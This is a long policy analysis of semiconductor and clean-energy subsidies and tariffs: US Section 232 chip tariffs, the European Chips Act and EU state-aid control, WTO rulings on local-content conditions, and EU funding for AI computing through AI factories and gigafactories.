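President Trump has said that tariffs work better than grants for getting companies to build in the US, and in March 2025 he asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. Congress kept the Act and raised the tax credit. The administration then added tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

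The first chip tariff, set at 25 percent, took effect on 15 January 2026 and applies to very few chips. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists two AI processors, the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X, among the products covered. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and most other uses in the country. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the US to foreign buyers, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that American buyers imported computers worth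 $143.2 billion between January and June 2026 and paid almost none of the tariff on them.

The exemption for data centres may not last. Commerce had to report on that market by 1 July 2026 but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). A technology trade association estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

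The proclamation also proposes a second stage, with higher tariffs on a much wider range of chips and relief for companies that invest in American production. In September 2026 Lutnick said that companies producing in the US would pay no tariffs and that others should expect them, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reports that the plan could also cover servers, laptops and games consoles. Tariffs on those products would close the gap that weakens countervailing duties on chips.

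Some companies already receive both a subsidy and protection from imports. In August 2026, Trump imposed a 15 percent tariff and minimum prices on products made from polysilicon, a raw material for chips and solar panels that comes mainly from China, according to Reuters' *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026). Hemlock Semiconductor, which makes polysilicon in Michigan, has a CHIPS Act award of up to $325 million.

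The tariffs are easier to challenge at the WTO than the grants. The US has promised other members not to charge duties on most chips, so a 25 percent tariff breaks that promise unless the security exception covers it. Relief from the tariff could also be a subsidy, because the government gives up revenue it would otherwise collect.

A deal that Commerce announced with Taiwan in January 2026 shows how much such relief could be worth. A Taiwanese company with a new plant in the US may import chips equal to 1.5 times the plant's capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and 2.5 times the planned capacity during construction. If the finished plant can make $4 billion of chips a year, the company may import $6 billion duty-free. With a general chip tariff of 25 percent, the company would save $1.5 billion a year, which over five years is more than TSMC's entire CHIPS Act grant.

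Whether this relief is a prohibited subsidy depends on how officials calculate it. In 2000 the Appellate Body ruled against Canada for letting some carmakers import cars duty-free if they made at least as many in Canada, by value, as they sold there. To import another $1 million of cars, a carmaker had to export $1 million of cars, which made the relief an export subsidy. The Taiwanese formula depends on a plant's capacity, regardless of where its chips are sold, so it probably avoids that problem. But if the US let laptop makers import more duty-free chips for every American chip they bought, the relief would depend on using domestic goods and would be prohibited.

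## The European Chips Act and EU state-aid control

The EU also subsidises chip plants, but member governments supply most of the money and may not pay it until the European Commission approves. This control dates from 1957, long before the WTO existed. The EU treaty generally bans national aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member countries, because governments that outbid their neighbours for factories damage their shared market.

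### What the Chips Act pays for

The Commission proposed the European Chips Act in February 2022, after a chip shortage had cut German carmakers' output to its 1975 level. The Act took effect in September 2023. It funds research and test production lines, sets out when governments may subsidise factories, and creates emergency powers for shortages.

The Commission announced €43 billion of investment by 2030 and hoped that companies would add about as much again. The European Court of Auditors, in *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025), traced where the €43 billion was supposed to come from:

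| Source | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Member governments | €35.3 billion |
| EU programmes under the Commission's direct control | €4.5 billion |
| Equity investment that EU funds should attract | €2.1 billion |
| Other EU money | €1.4 billion |

The EU's €4.5 billion share of the Chips Act's headline €43 billion came mainly from two general programmes, Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for technology, so very little of the total was new EU money. About half of the total, €21.9 billion, was for "first-of-a-kind" factories and depended on decisions by national governments and private investors.

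A first-of-a-kind factory must bring to Europe a product or manufacturing process that no comparable plant there offers. The product or process does not have to be new to the world, so a company can qualify with a process it has used in Asia for ten years.

In return for faster permits, some factories agree to accept priority orders. The Commission can issue these orders only in a declared crisis, when a serious shortage threatens sectors such as healthcare or defence. Member governments declare the crisis by a qualified majority, for up to twelve months at a time. A priority order requires a factory to make certain chips first, even if it has to break other contracts, and the factory does not owe those customers damages. According to the auditors, this power cannot have any effect before 2028. They also question how well it will work, because factories need time to switch between chips,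 even similar ones.

### How the Commission approves aid

Article 107(3)(c) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows aid that develops an economic activity without harming trade between member countries too much. The Commission first asks whether the aid is necessary and has an incentive effect, meaning that the company would not make the investment without it. It then limits the aid to the funding gap and weighs the benefits against the harm to competitors.

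The funding gap is the smallest payment that would make the company choose the European plant:

funding gap = value of the company's best alternative − value of the plant without aid

Each value is the project's expected earnings, discounted to today, minus its cost. If the alternative is to build nothing, its value is zero. Suppose a plant costs €10 billion and is expected to earn €800 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those earnings are worth about €4.9 billion today. Without aid, the company would lose about €5.1 billion, and the government may pay up to that amount.

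The estimated gap depends heavily on forecasts. At a discount rate of 8 percent, it falls to €4.6 billion. If the plant earns €1 billion a year and the rate stays at 10 percent, the gap is only €3.9 billion. The company knows its business better than the Commission does, and it has a reason to predict low profits.

Profit sharing reduces this problem. Lexxion's *Individual Aid to Support Reduction of CO2 Emissions* quotes a Spanish case about cutting carbon emissions in which the company had to return 70 percent of any surplus and could keep the rest as a reward for efficiency. If the plant in the example received €5.1 billion and then earned €1 billion a year, the company's surplus would be worth about €1.2 billion today. Under the Spanish terms, it would return about €860 million and keep €370 million. It would still gain from a pessimistic forecast, but much less.

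### Dresden and Magdeburg

In August 2024 the Commission let Germany give €5 billion to European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) for a chip plant in Dresden. TSMC owns 70 percent of ESMC, and the European chip companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10 percent each, according to The Next Web's *TSMC’s first chip factory in Europe gets €5B state aid from Germany* (2024). The plant will cost €10 billion, according to GTAI's *TSMC Breaks Ground, Secures Subsidy for German Plant* (2024), so the aid covers about half.

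The Commission set out its reasons in *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024). The plant will make chips for cars and industrial machines with 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre technology. This technology is well behind the leading edge, but no other mass-production plant in Europe offered the same combination of features. The Commission found that ESMC would not build the plant without the aid and that €5 billion did not exceed a proven funding gap, although its announcement did not include the figures. ESMC must share unexpectedly high profits with Germany and accept priority orders in a crisis.

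To limit the harm to competition, ESMC will take orders from any customer, including rivals of its three European owners. Small companies and universities will get special access. The plant should reach its full output of 480,000 wafers a year by 2029.

The Commission may have overestimated the aid ESMC needed. Bosch, Infineon and NXP gain a nearby supplier as well as a share of ESMC's profits, and the Commission would have missed the value of that supply if it looked only at ESMC's own cash flows.

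Intel planned to spend more than €30 billion on two leading-edge plants in Magdeburg, and Germany offered almost €10 billion in aid. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Germany had not paid the aid because the Commission had not approved it. In the US, by contrast, Intel can keep its award despite the delays in Ohio.

Germany offered to cover about a third of the cost of Intel's project and about half of ESMC's. Only ESMC's project survived, but probably not because of the larger subsidy. ESMC's owners include companies that need its chips, while Intel was losing money and still had to find enough outside customers for its most advanced factories. A funding-gap calculation can show how much aid would make a plant profitable at a forecast level of sales, but the aid does not guarantee those sales.

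### The 20 percent target

The EU wants to make 20 percent of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips, by value, by 2030. The auditors concluded that the Chips Act was very unlikely to achieve this. They cited the Commission's July 2024 forecast that the EU's share would be 11.7 percent in 2030.

They also found that the target had a faulty starting point. The Commission had said that Europe's share should double from 10 percent in 2020, but that figure measured the revenue of EU-headquartered companies across the whole chip industry, including equipment makers, not the production of cutting-edge chips in Europe. Only two companies made 5-nanometre chips in 2020, in Taiwan and South Korea, and the EU could make nothing below 22 nanometres.

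The planned funding was also too small. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, estimated in 2022 that Europe would need to invest €251 billion by 2030 to reach 20 percent, and €63 billion just to keep 8 percent. The Chips Act aimed for €86 billion, including private money. ASML benefits from subsidies to chip factories because it sells them machines, but the plan would be adequate only if ASML's estimate were about three times too high.

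By the time of the audit, the Commission had identified 13 actual or possible first-of-a-kind projects and approved aid for four. Only two of the 13 would have made chips below 5 nanometres, and Intel had put both on hold. A new plant takes four to five years to build, so one approved in 2025 might not produce anything until 2030.

Approvals have since increased. Lotito (2026), in *The European Chips Act*, counts 11 projects with more than €32 billion of public and private investment by November 2025, and reports that yearly chip investment in the EU is about five times its earlier level. EU manufacturing capacity is expected to grow by 38 percent by 2030, but its share of world capacity is still expected to be only about 8 percent because other regions are building too. This share is lower than the 11.7 percent forecast partly because it measures factory capacity rather than revenue. In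 September 2025 all 27 member governments called the target unrealistic and too broad.

The target may also have encouraged the wrong plants. The pandemic shortage mainly affected older chips, and European companies surveyed in 2022 expected to need 65- to 90-nanometre chips most. By that standard, the Dresden plant is a better response to the shortage than the Magdeburg plant would have been, though it adds nothing to the supply of chips below 5 nanometres.

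### A second Chips Act

The Commission proposed a replacement for the Chips Act on 3 June 2026, in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It would expand the first-of-a-kind category to cover special materials, equipment, circuit boards, packaging, and chip design linked to manufacturing. The Commission could also select "strategic projects" for support from the EU's next long-term budget. The first priority is a plant for AI chips and other advanced semiconductors, and it could begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

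The first Act mostly helped producers, and the second would also try to find them customers. The Commission expects new data centres, including EU-backed AI gigafactories, to buy European chips. Public buyers could consider security of supply as well as price when buying chip-containing equipment for essential services or critical infrastructure. The Commission's chosen policy includes incentives to buy domestic or equivalent chips, so the security criterion could become a preference for European goods.

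How far WTO rules allow that preference depends on the buyer. The GATT lets governments favour domestic goods when buying for their own use, but not when buying goods to make products for commercial sale. This limit could matter for a public electricity company. The EU has also joined a separate WTO agreement that opens many public contracts to suppliers from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China has not joined, so a rule against Chinese chips would be easier to defend than one that also excluded Taiwanese chips. WTO rules would prohibit a government from subsidising a carmaker on condition that it used European chips.

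The Commission's internal review board rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January 2026. It accepted a revised version in March, but still thought it included too little about incentives for trusted chips and the risk of wasting money. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 28 October.

### Approval before payment

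EU control and WTO rules both deal with subsidies that harm competitors elsewhere, but they work very differently.

| | EU state-aid control | WTO subsidy rules |
|---|---|---|
| When control begins | Normally before payment | When another member complains or investigates |
| Who decides | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | A panel, or the importing country for a duty |
| Whose harm counts | Competitors within the EU market | Other WTO members |
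| Are subsidies to services covered? | Yes | No |
| Main remedy | Block the aid or recover it with interest | Change future conduct, or face retaliation or a duty |

Approval before payment suits chip plants because a government can still change the amount or refuse to pay. A WTO complaint usually comes after the money has been spent on construction. The Commission can also act without another government taking the political risk of complaining.

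The European Commission's power to order the recovery of illegal aid is a real threat to companies. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion from Apple for unlawful tax benefits, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024. In another decision, described by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission barred Spain from paying compensation that an arbitration tribunal had awarded over cuts to renewable-energy support, because the payment would itself be illegal aid. At the WTO, only the Australian car-leather ruling has required a company to repay a subsidy in full.

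The Commission is independent of the government that pays the aid, but it designed the Chips Act and wants more factories. The auditors note that the department responsible for the Act now helps assess each project's technology and wider benefits. This adds expertise, but it also gives a supporter of the policy a role in approving the aid. State-aid control does not apply to money that the EU awards directly, so shifting from national to EU funding would remove some subsidies from this control. WTO rules would still apply to those subsidies if they supported goods.

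### Why EU approval does not settle WTO legality

When the Commission approved the Dresden aid, it found that the aid would have a limited effect on competition and trade "within the EU". It did not decide whether a chipmaker in Malaysia or the US would lose sales. Other WTO members have not agreed to be bound by the Commission's decisions. In a WTO dispute, the Commission would represent the EU and defend the aid it had approved.

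The Commission's state-aid decision could help a complainant at the WTO. The complainant would have to show what ESMC would have done without the aid, and the Commission has already found that ESMC would not have built the plant. A panel could disagree with that finding, but the EU would find it awkward to argue that the aid made no difference. The complainant would still have to prove commercial harm.

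EU approval of the aid would not prevent a countervailing duty, which could be very high. Suppose the Dresden plant receives the whole €5 billion as it reaches full output, and sells 480,000 wafers a year at €3,000 each, for yearly sales of €1.44 billion. Under the American method, with the aid spread over five years at a discount rate of 8 percent, the first-year benefit would be about €1.3 billion, or 90 percent of sales. Germany will probably pay earlier and in stages, which would lower the rate. The duty would also matter little if most of the chips stayed in Europe.

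### Did the EU relax its rules?

Critics say the EU weakened its state-aid control to keep up with foreign subsidies. In 2022 the Commission said that governments could cover up to 100 percent of a proven funding gap for chip projects. In March 2023 it went further for clean technology and let governments match foreign offers, under certain conditions, when a company might otherwise build its factory outside Europe. The Commission's *Framework for State Aid measures to support the Clean Industrial Deal* (2025) sets out the current rules for clean-technology aid, which run until the end of 2030.

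The main fear is that rich countries will outbid the rest. The auditors searched for aid to ten chip companies up to January 2022 and found €1.6 billion, 83 percent of it from France and Germany. Lotito notes that the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, warned in 2023 that looser rules must not damage the single market.

The Commission answers that it still limits aid to what a project needs. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that the Dresden plant's openness to all customers would limit any distortion. Her successor, Teresa Ribera, defended the 2025 framework as a way to speed up clean investment while ensuring that governments spend public money well, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils ‘CISAF’ framework to support investment in clean technologies*. The Commission also argues that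 action at EU level can limit "subsidy races" between member countries. Chip companies, by contrast, complain that approval takes too long.

The Commission's answer is stronger for subsidy races within Europe than for those with other continents. Suppose the company in the earlier example could build abroad and just break even. If a foreign government offers it €2 billion, building abroad becomes worth €2 billion to the company, and the European funding gap rises from €5.1 billion to €7.1 billion. The Commission could approve the larger sum without relaxing its test. If the foreign government applied the same test, it could raise its own offer in response.

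## Clean-technology subsidies tied to local content

Governments that subsidise wind and solar power often want the turbines and panels made domestically, so they pay more to projects that use local equipment, or pay only those projects. Since 2010, four disputes over such conditions have reached a WTO ruling, and the government defending the condition lost each time.

| Programme | Complainant | Complaint filed | Last ruling |
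|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's feed-in tariff (DS412, DS426) | Japan, EU | September 2010, August 2011 | May 2013 |
| India's solar mission (DS456) | US | February 2013 | September 2016 |
| Incentives in eight US states (DS510) | India | September 2016 | June 2019 |
| US Inflation Reduction Act (DS623) | China | March 2024 | January 2026 |

Each case took less than four years, while the aircraft panels took almost six years just to issue their reports. A panel hearing a local-content case can find most of what it needs in the text of a law or contract.

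### Ontario's feed-in tariff

In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario introduced a feed-in tariff, which guaranteed wind and solar producers a price for their electricity, usually for 20 years. The Ontario Power Authority, a public agency, bought the power, paying 13.5 Canadian cents a kilowatt-hour for onshore wind and up to 80.2 cents for small rooftop solar systems. Developers had to carry out a minimum share of each project in Ontario, which for large wind farms was 25 percent at first and 50 percent from 2012.

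Japan and the EU argued that this condition treated imported equipment less favourably than local equipment, contrary to GATT Article III:4. They also relied on the Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures (TRIMs), which forbids investment rules that break Article III, and on the SCM Agreement's ban on local-content subsidies.

Canada argued that Ontario was buying electricity for the public, and that the GATT lets governments favour domestic goods in their own purchases. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because Ontario was buying electricity but discriminating against foreign turbines and solar panels, which do not compete with electricity. Canada therefore lost under the GATT and the TRIMs Agreement. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *World Trade Organization strikes down climate industrial strategy again* contrasts Canada's defence with the very different one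 the US chose in the clean-energy case.

### Why nobody could find a benefit

The subsidy claim ended differently because it required proof that the producer received a benefit. A local-content condition can violate Article III:4 even if no one receives a subsidy, but to prove a prohibited subsidy, Japan and the EU had to show that Ontario paid more than the market would have.

One way to measure the benefit was to compare what Ontario paid with the wholesale price of electricity. If ordinary power sold for 4 cents and Ontario paid 13.5 cents for wind power, the benefit would be 9.5 cents. Two of the three panellists rejected this comparison because Ontario's wholesale market did not attract enough investment to keep the province reliably supplied, and they concluded that Japan and the EU had not proved a benefit. The third thought the contracts left most wind and solar producers better off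 because they could not have entered the market without them.

The Appellate Body overturned the majority's finding but did not simply adopt the dissent. It reasoned that wind and solar plants could not compete on price with gas, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants, and had a market only because Ontario had decided that part of its electricity should come from them. A government may create a market in this way, and doing so is not in itself a subsidy. The Appellate Body therefore concluded that the price Ontario paid should be compared with the price that wind producers would get in a competitive market for wind power.

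No such price was readily available, because Ontario's public agency was the main buyer of new wind power and had set the price itself. Comparing the guaranteed price with itself would always show a benefit of zero. An auction would provide a separate price for comparison. If competing wind developers would have accepted 11 cents, a guaranteed price of 13.5 cents includes a benefit of 2.5 cents. Ontario had held tenders for renewable power before 2009, but the panel had not established enough facts about prices for the Appellate Body to finish the calculation, so the WTO never decided whether the feed-in tariff was a subsidy.

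Comparing wind power only with other wind power is reasonable because otherwise almost any contract to buy clean power for more than the price of coal power would confer a benefit, even though the coal price leaves out the cost of pollution. But this approach also gives governments a reason to define markets narrowly. A ministry that paid high prices for chips from "trusted" factories could claim that the market for trusted chips exists only because of its own policy. That claim would be weaker than Ontario's, because the Appellate Body distinguished between creating a market and helping companies in an existing one, and chips already have a world market.

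Canada also had more time to comply because it had lost only under the GATT and TRIMs, not under the SCM Agreement, which requires a government to withdraw a prohibited subsidy without delay. It agreed on ten months with Japan and the EU, and they later extended the deadline to June 2014. Ontario stopped offering the tariff to large projects, and it lowered and then removed the required local share for small ones. Small projects could still get a guaranteed price.

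### India's solar mission

India launched a national solar programme in 2010. The government bought electricity from solar developers under 25-year contracts and resold it to distribution companies. In the first round, developers that used crystalline silicon, the most common solar technology, had to buy Indian-made modules. In the second, the cells inside the modules had to be Indian too. Neither round restricted thin-film panels, a rival technology, and many developers imported those.

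The US originally complained under the SCM Agreement as well but dropped those claims before the case went to a panel. By then the Appellate Body had ruled in the Ontario case, and the US would have faced the same difficulty in proving a benefit. It relied instead on Article III:4 and TRIMs, which did not require that proof.

India offered several defences, according to the WTO's appeal report. Like Canada, it claimed the exemption for government procurement. It argued that solar cells and modules are so essential to solar power that buying the electricity amounts to buying them. The Appellate Body applied its Ontario ruling and held that the government had bought only electricity.

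India also relied on GATT Article XX(j), which excuses measures essential to obtaining products in short supply. It argued that it made too few solar cells and depended on imports. But the Appellate Body held that a product is in short supply only if the quantity available from all sources, including imports, does not meet demand. Indian developers could import as many cells as they needed. Under India's reading, any country without its own industry could claim a shortage.

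The last defence, Article XX(d), covers measures needed to secure compliance with a country's laws. India cited its electricity law, its climate plan and international commitments such as the UN climate convention. The Appellate Body found that India had not identified a law that the local-content condition served to enforce, since a general commitment to sustainable development does not require power companies to buy Indian solar cells.

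India had until December 2017 to comply and said it had. The US disagreed and asked for permission to retaliate. The dispute continued until June 2023, when the two countries agreed to end six of their WTO cases, including this one. By then India was protecting its panel makers in other ways. It kept the local-content condition for projects that supply the government's own needs, put a 40 percent tariff on imported modules in 2022 and began paying companies to build solar factories.

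### American state incentives

India complained about similar conditions in eight American states one week before the Appellate Body ruled against it. Most of these schemes allowed foreign equipment but paid more for local equipment. Washington State, for example, offered owners of solar panels 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, or up to 54 cents if the panels and the inverter (which converts their output for the grid) came from Washington. Delaware gave electricity companies extra credit towards their renewable-energy quotas for power from equipment made in the state.

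The US mainly answered that India had not proved its case. The panel ruled for India in June 2019 under Article III:4. A bonus for local equipment breaks the rule even if buyers of imported equipment still get the basic payment, because the bonus gives buyers a reason to prefer the local product. Having ruled on that ground, the panel did not decide the subsidy claims. The Ontario case, the Indian case and this one therefore all ended without a finding that a local-content condition was a prohibited subsidy.

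The US appealed in August 2019, four months before the Appellate Body stopped functioning. It never decided the appeal, and the two governments dropped the dispute in the 2023 settlement. The panel's ruling therefore never obliged any state to change its law.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

In March 2024 China complained to the WTO about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The main claims that survived concerned a bonus for wind farms, solar farms and other clean power plants that meet local-content conditions. A plant's owner can take either an investment credit, based on what the plant costs to build, or a production credit, based on how much electricity it produces. The bonus is added to whichever credit the owner takes, and it raises the investment credit by ten percentage points, according to Galbraith and Wu (2026) in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*.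 A $100 million solar farm that qualifies for a 30 percent credit gets $30 million with imported equipment and $40 million if it meets the local-content conditions.

To meet the conditions, the owner must use only structural steel and iron from the US, and American products must make up a minimum share of the cost of manufactured parts, such as solar panels and turbine blades. That minimum was 40 percent before 2025 and rises to 55 percent in 2027.

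China had also challenged the credit for buyers of new electric cars. The US invoked the GATT's security exception to defend part of this credit, a rule against Chinese and certain other foreign suppliers, according to USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025). The panel never had to rule on this defense because Congress's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed in July 2025, ended the credit on 30 September, and China withdrew its claims three days later, according to Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026). The same law ended the credits for used and commercial electric vehicles on that date, and those for home solar panels and home energy improvements at the end of 2025.

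Congress did not end the disputed bonus, but it is phasing out much of what China challenged, for reasons unrelated to the WTO. A wind or solar farm that starts construction after 4 July 2026 must begin operating by the end of 2027 to receive the tax credit, and only projects that receive the credit can get the bonus.

The US did not deny that the bonus broke the GATT, TRIMs and the SCM Agreement, but the panel still went through the definition of a subsidy. According to *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026), it found a subsidy whether the owner used the credit to reduce its own tax bill, took a payment, or transferred the credit to someone else for money. The benefit was much easier to identify than in the Ontario case. Ontario had received electricity for its money, so the judges needed a market price to compare with the price it paid. The US government gets nothing in exchange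 for a tax credit, so the owner is plainly better off.

### The public-morals defence

The US defended the bonus under GATT Article XX(a), which excuses measures necessary to protect public morals. It argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through unfair competition, forced labour, theft and coercion, which violate American standards of right and wrong. The bonus, it said, would protect those standards by reducing reliance on China.

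The panel accepted that the American public has moral objections to forced labour and theft, which China did not dispute. It was not persuaded that the same was true of unfair competition. American law forbids particular kinds of anticompetitive conduct, but the US was objecting to a much wider range of Chinese policies. China also produced evidence that the US itself intervenes heavily in markets, citing the CHIPS Act, fossil-fuel subsidies and presidential orders that seek American "dominance" in energy and AI. The panel thought this cast doubt on whether Americans have a general moral objection to such intervention. It also found that the US had not explained clearly enough what the moral standard on coercion was.

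The panel then asked whether Congress had designed the bonus to protect any of these morals. The text of the law did not mention them. Ministers and senators had spoken of supply chains, energy security and manufacturing jobs. The conditions themselves did not fit the moral explanation either:

- A solar farm built with Chinese steel loses the $10 million bonus but keeps the $30 million credit.
- Steel from Canada or Japan disqualifies a project from the bonus just as Chinese steel does, although the US had not accused those countries of the same conduct.
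- Even at the strictest threshold, up to 45 percent of the manufactured content can come from China.

The defence failed at this first step, so the panel did not consider whether the bonus was necessary. The panel seems right about the design. A government that wanted to keep out goods made with forced labour would ban those goods, wherever they came from, and would have no reason to exclude Canadian steel.

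Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, thought the exceptions for conserving natural resources or protecting life and health would have been more plausible. Naidu reports that Tucker suspected the Trump administration did not want to defend its predecessor's climate policy. Those exceptions would at least have matched the stated purpose of much of the law. But the US would still have had to explain how using American parts in a solar farm reduces emissions, since a kilowatt-hour from imported panels replaces just as much coal power.

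### An appeal and an expired deadline

The panel recommended that the US withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. USTR responded that existing WTO rules cannot deal with harmful excess capacity, according to Reuters' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The US had appealed on 23 February to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases, so the deadline had no legal force. By July 2026, governments had appealed more than thirty panel reports in this way, and according to Naidu, developing countries filed more than half of those appeals.

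Naidu describes the American measure as a prohibited subsidy regime worth hundreds of billions of dollars, citing estimates of $936 billion to $1.97 trillion over ten years. Those estimates cover all the law's energy subsidies, but the ruling applies only to the bonus, as the Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden’s Clean Energy Law* emphasises. Most of the money was never in dispute. Naidu makes a stronger point with the wider complaint that the US can ignore a ruling that a smaller country would find hard to resist, because few countries could retaliate effectively against the US.

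### New complaints about India and Europe

China has since brought two of the nine disputes that were pending against India in August 2026, according to *India's WTO battles* (2026). The first, from October 2025, concerns incentives for batteries, cars and car parts, and electric passenger cars. The second challenges solar subsidies and, separately, tariffs on technology products such as phones. *WTO to Review Chinese Complaint Over India's Solar, IT Measures* (2026) reports that the WTO agreed on 23 June 2026 to set up a panel for the second dispute.

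India's battery scheme will test how far the ban on local-content conditions extends. It requires a battery maker to reach 25 percent "domestic value addition" within two years and 60 percent within five. A company can add some of this value by paying Indian workers to process imported materials in its own factory, so India can argue that the scheme requires production in India, which WTO rules allow, rather than the use of Indian goods. China could reply that battery makers cannot realistically reach 60 percent without buying Indian materials. India's electric-car scheme offers a different benefit, a reduced tariff on a limited number of imported cars, to companies that invest in an Indian factory and meet similar value targets.

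India is outside the MPIA, so it could block a ruling by appealing into the void.

The EU may also face a WTO case. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act with "Made in EU" conditions for public support. Some foreign investors would also have to buy at least 30 percent of their inputs within the EU. China objected at a WTO committee the following month that these conditions would breach TRIMs. The EU replied that it had designed the proposal to respect its international commitments. Unlike India, the EU could not block a ruling in China's favor by appealing.

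### Should green subsidies have an exception?

Supporters of an environmental exception point out that polluters often do not pay for the damage their emissions cause. A clean-energy subsidy can correct part of this problem, and if it helps manufacturers learn to make cheaper solar panels, buyers in other countries gain as well. But the SCM Agreement has no exception for environmental benefits. It applies the same tests to a solar factory grant that reduces emissions and an equally large grant that only keeps a failing company open. Lawyers disagree about whether the GATT's exceptions can excuse a breach of the SCM Agreement.

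African governments have proposed reviving Article 8 of the agreement, which protected some research, regional and environmental subsidies from challenge until it lapsed. They consider its limits too low for the investment that climate change requires. Naidu calls this the most precise proposal from developing countries, and would also protect those countries' local-content conditions.

That addition would be a much larger change than bringing back Article 8, which protected subsidies from countervailing duties and claims of commercial harm but did not suspend the ban on local-content subsidies. If Article 8 had still been in force, it would not have shielded any of the four programmes from that ban.

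The usual objection to local-content conditions is that cutting emissions does not require them. If a government has $10 million to spend on solar panels, and an imported panel costs $100 while an equally good local one costs $130, it can buy 100,000 imported panels but only about 77,000 local ones. The condition therefore reduces the clean power it gets by 23 percent. India's 2013 solar round allowed a rough comparison, because half of its 750 megawatts carried a local-content condition and half did not. Developers asked for larger grants in the half with the condition.

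Politicians may need a local-content condition to win support for a subsidy. Voters who would reject a subsidy for Chinese solar panels may accept one that creates jobs in their own district, and without the subsidy nobody builds the solar farm. A larger local industry can also protect a country if foreign supplies are cut off. These are serious arguments for helping domestic factories, but a government can pay the factories directly. The Inflation Reduction Act also does this, through a separate credit for each solar cell, panel or battery that a company makes in the US. China did not include that credit in its complaint.

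Direct payments are harder for poor countries because the money must come from the budget. A local-content condition shifts much of the cost to developers and, through them, to people who buy electricity. This appeals to a government with little money, but it can raise the price of power for households that are already poor. International finance for factories in poor countries would be better than an exception allowing local-content conditions, if rich countries were willing to provide it.

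A general exception for green factories could also protect much of the Chinese support that the EU's countervailing duties now offset, if it covered electric cars. Negotiators would have to decide how large a green subsidy can be before its harm to foreign producers outweighs its environmental benefit.

### The same choice for chips

Governments can make the same mistake with chips. A government with $1 billion to spend on its memory-chip industry can give the money to chipmakers, as most programmes do, or to server makers on condition that they buy domestic chips. Chipmakers might gain about as much from the extra orders, but the payment to server makers is a prohibited subsidy, whatever the amount.

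This makes support for buyers riskier than much larger grants for factories, and the EU's proposed incentives to buy European chips would need careful drafting. But a government that loses a case over a local-content condition can remove the condition and keep the rest of its programme. Under the DS623 ruling, the owner of the $100 million solar farm would lose the $10 million bonus, but the US could still pay the other $30 million.

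## Public support for AI computing power

Governments also subsidise the computing that runs on the chips. The SCM Agreement covers subsidies to chipmakers, but rented computing is usually a service, and the WTO's rules on services contain no comparable limits on subsidies. Much of the public money for AI compute is therefore not subject to such limits, unless it comes with a condition about which chips a data centre may use.

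### EU AI factories and gigafactories

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and providers sell it by the GPU hour (one chip running for one hour). The EU provides GPU hours through 19 "AI factories", which are public supercomputers with technical support for AI developers. EU Space (2026) puts investment in supercomputers and AI factories at about €10 billion from 2021 to 2027. Small companies and start-ups can use the machines for free for innovation projects, and the largest projects get more than 50,000 GPU hours, according to Bayern Innovativ.

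The OECD's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU)* (2026) calls this free access an "in-kind compute subsidy". Its legal status is less clear. Providing a free service is a financial contribution and confers a benefit, but the access is probably not specific unless a few AI developers take most of the hours, because the SCM Agreement accepts company size as a neutral criterion and the machines serve industries from farming to finance.

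In the next, much larger stage, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, invited bids on 30 July 2026 for up to seven "AI gigafactories". CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* gives the funding limits, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the facilities' sizes.

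| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors at each site | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven sites got the maximum funding, the EU would pay €5 billion and national governments would match that amount. Only the first phase, about €1 billion of EU money, is firm. The rest depends on the next EU budget.

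The EU and the governments will pay by buying computing time, which makes them what EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls an "anchor customer". The SCM Agreement may therefore not cover this money. Its list of financial contributions includes governments providing goods or services and buying goods, but does not mention them buying services. The panel in the Boeing dispute concluded that purchases of services are not financial contributions. The Appellate Body declared that interpretation to be of no legal effect. The question is still open because the Appellate Body did not offer its own interpretation, as it thought the research contracts in the dispute were more like joint ventures than purchases.

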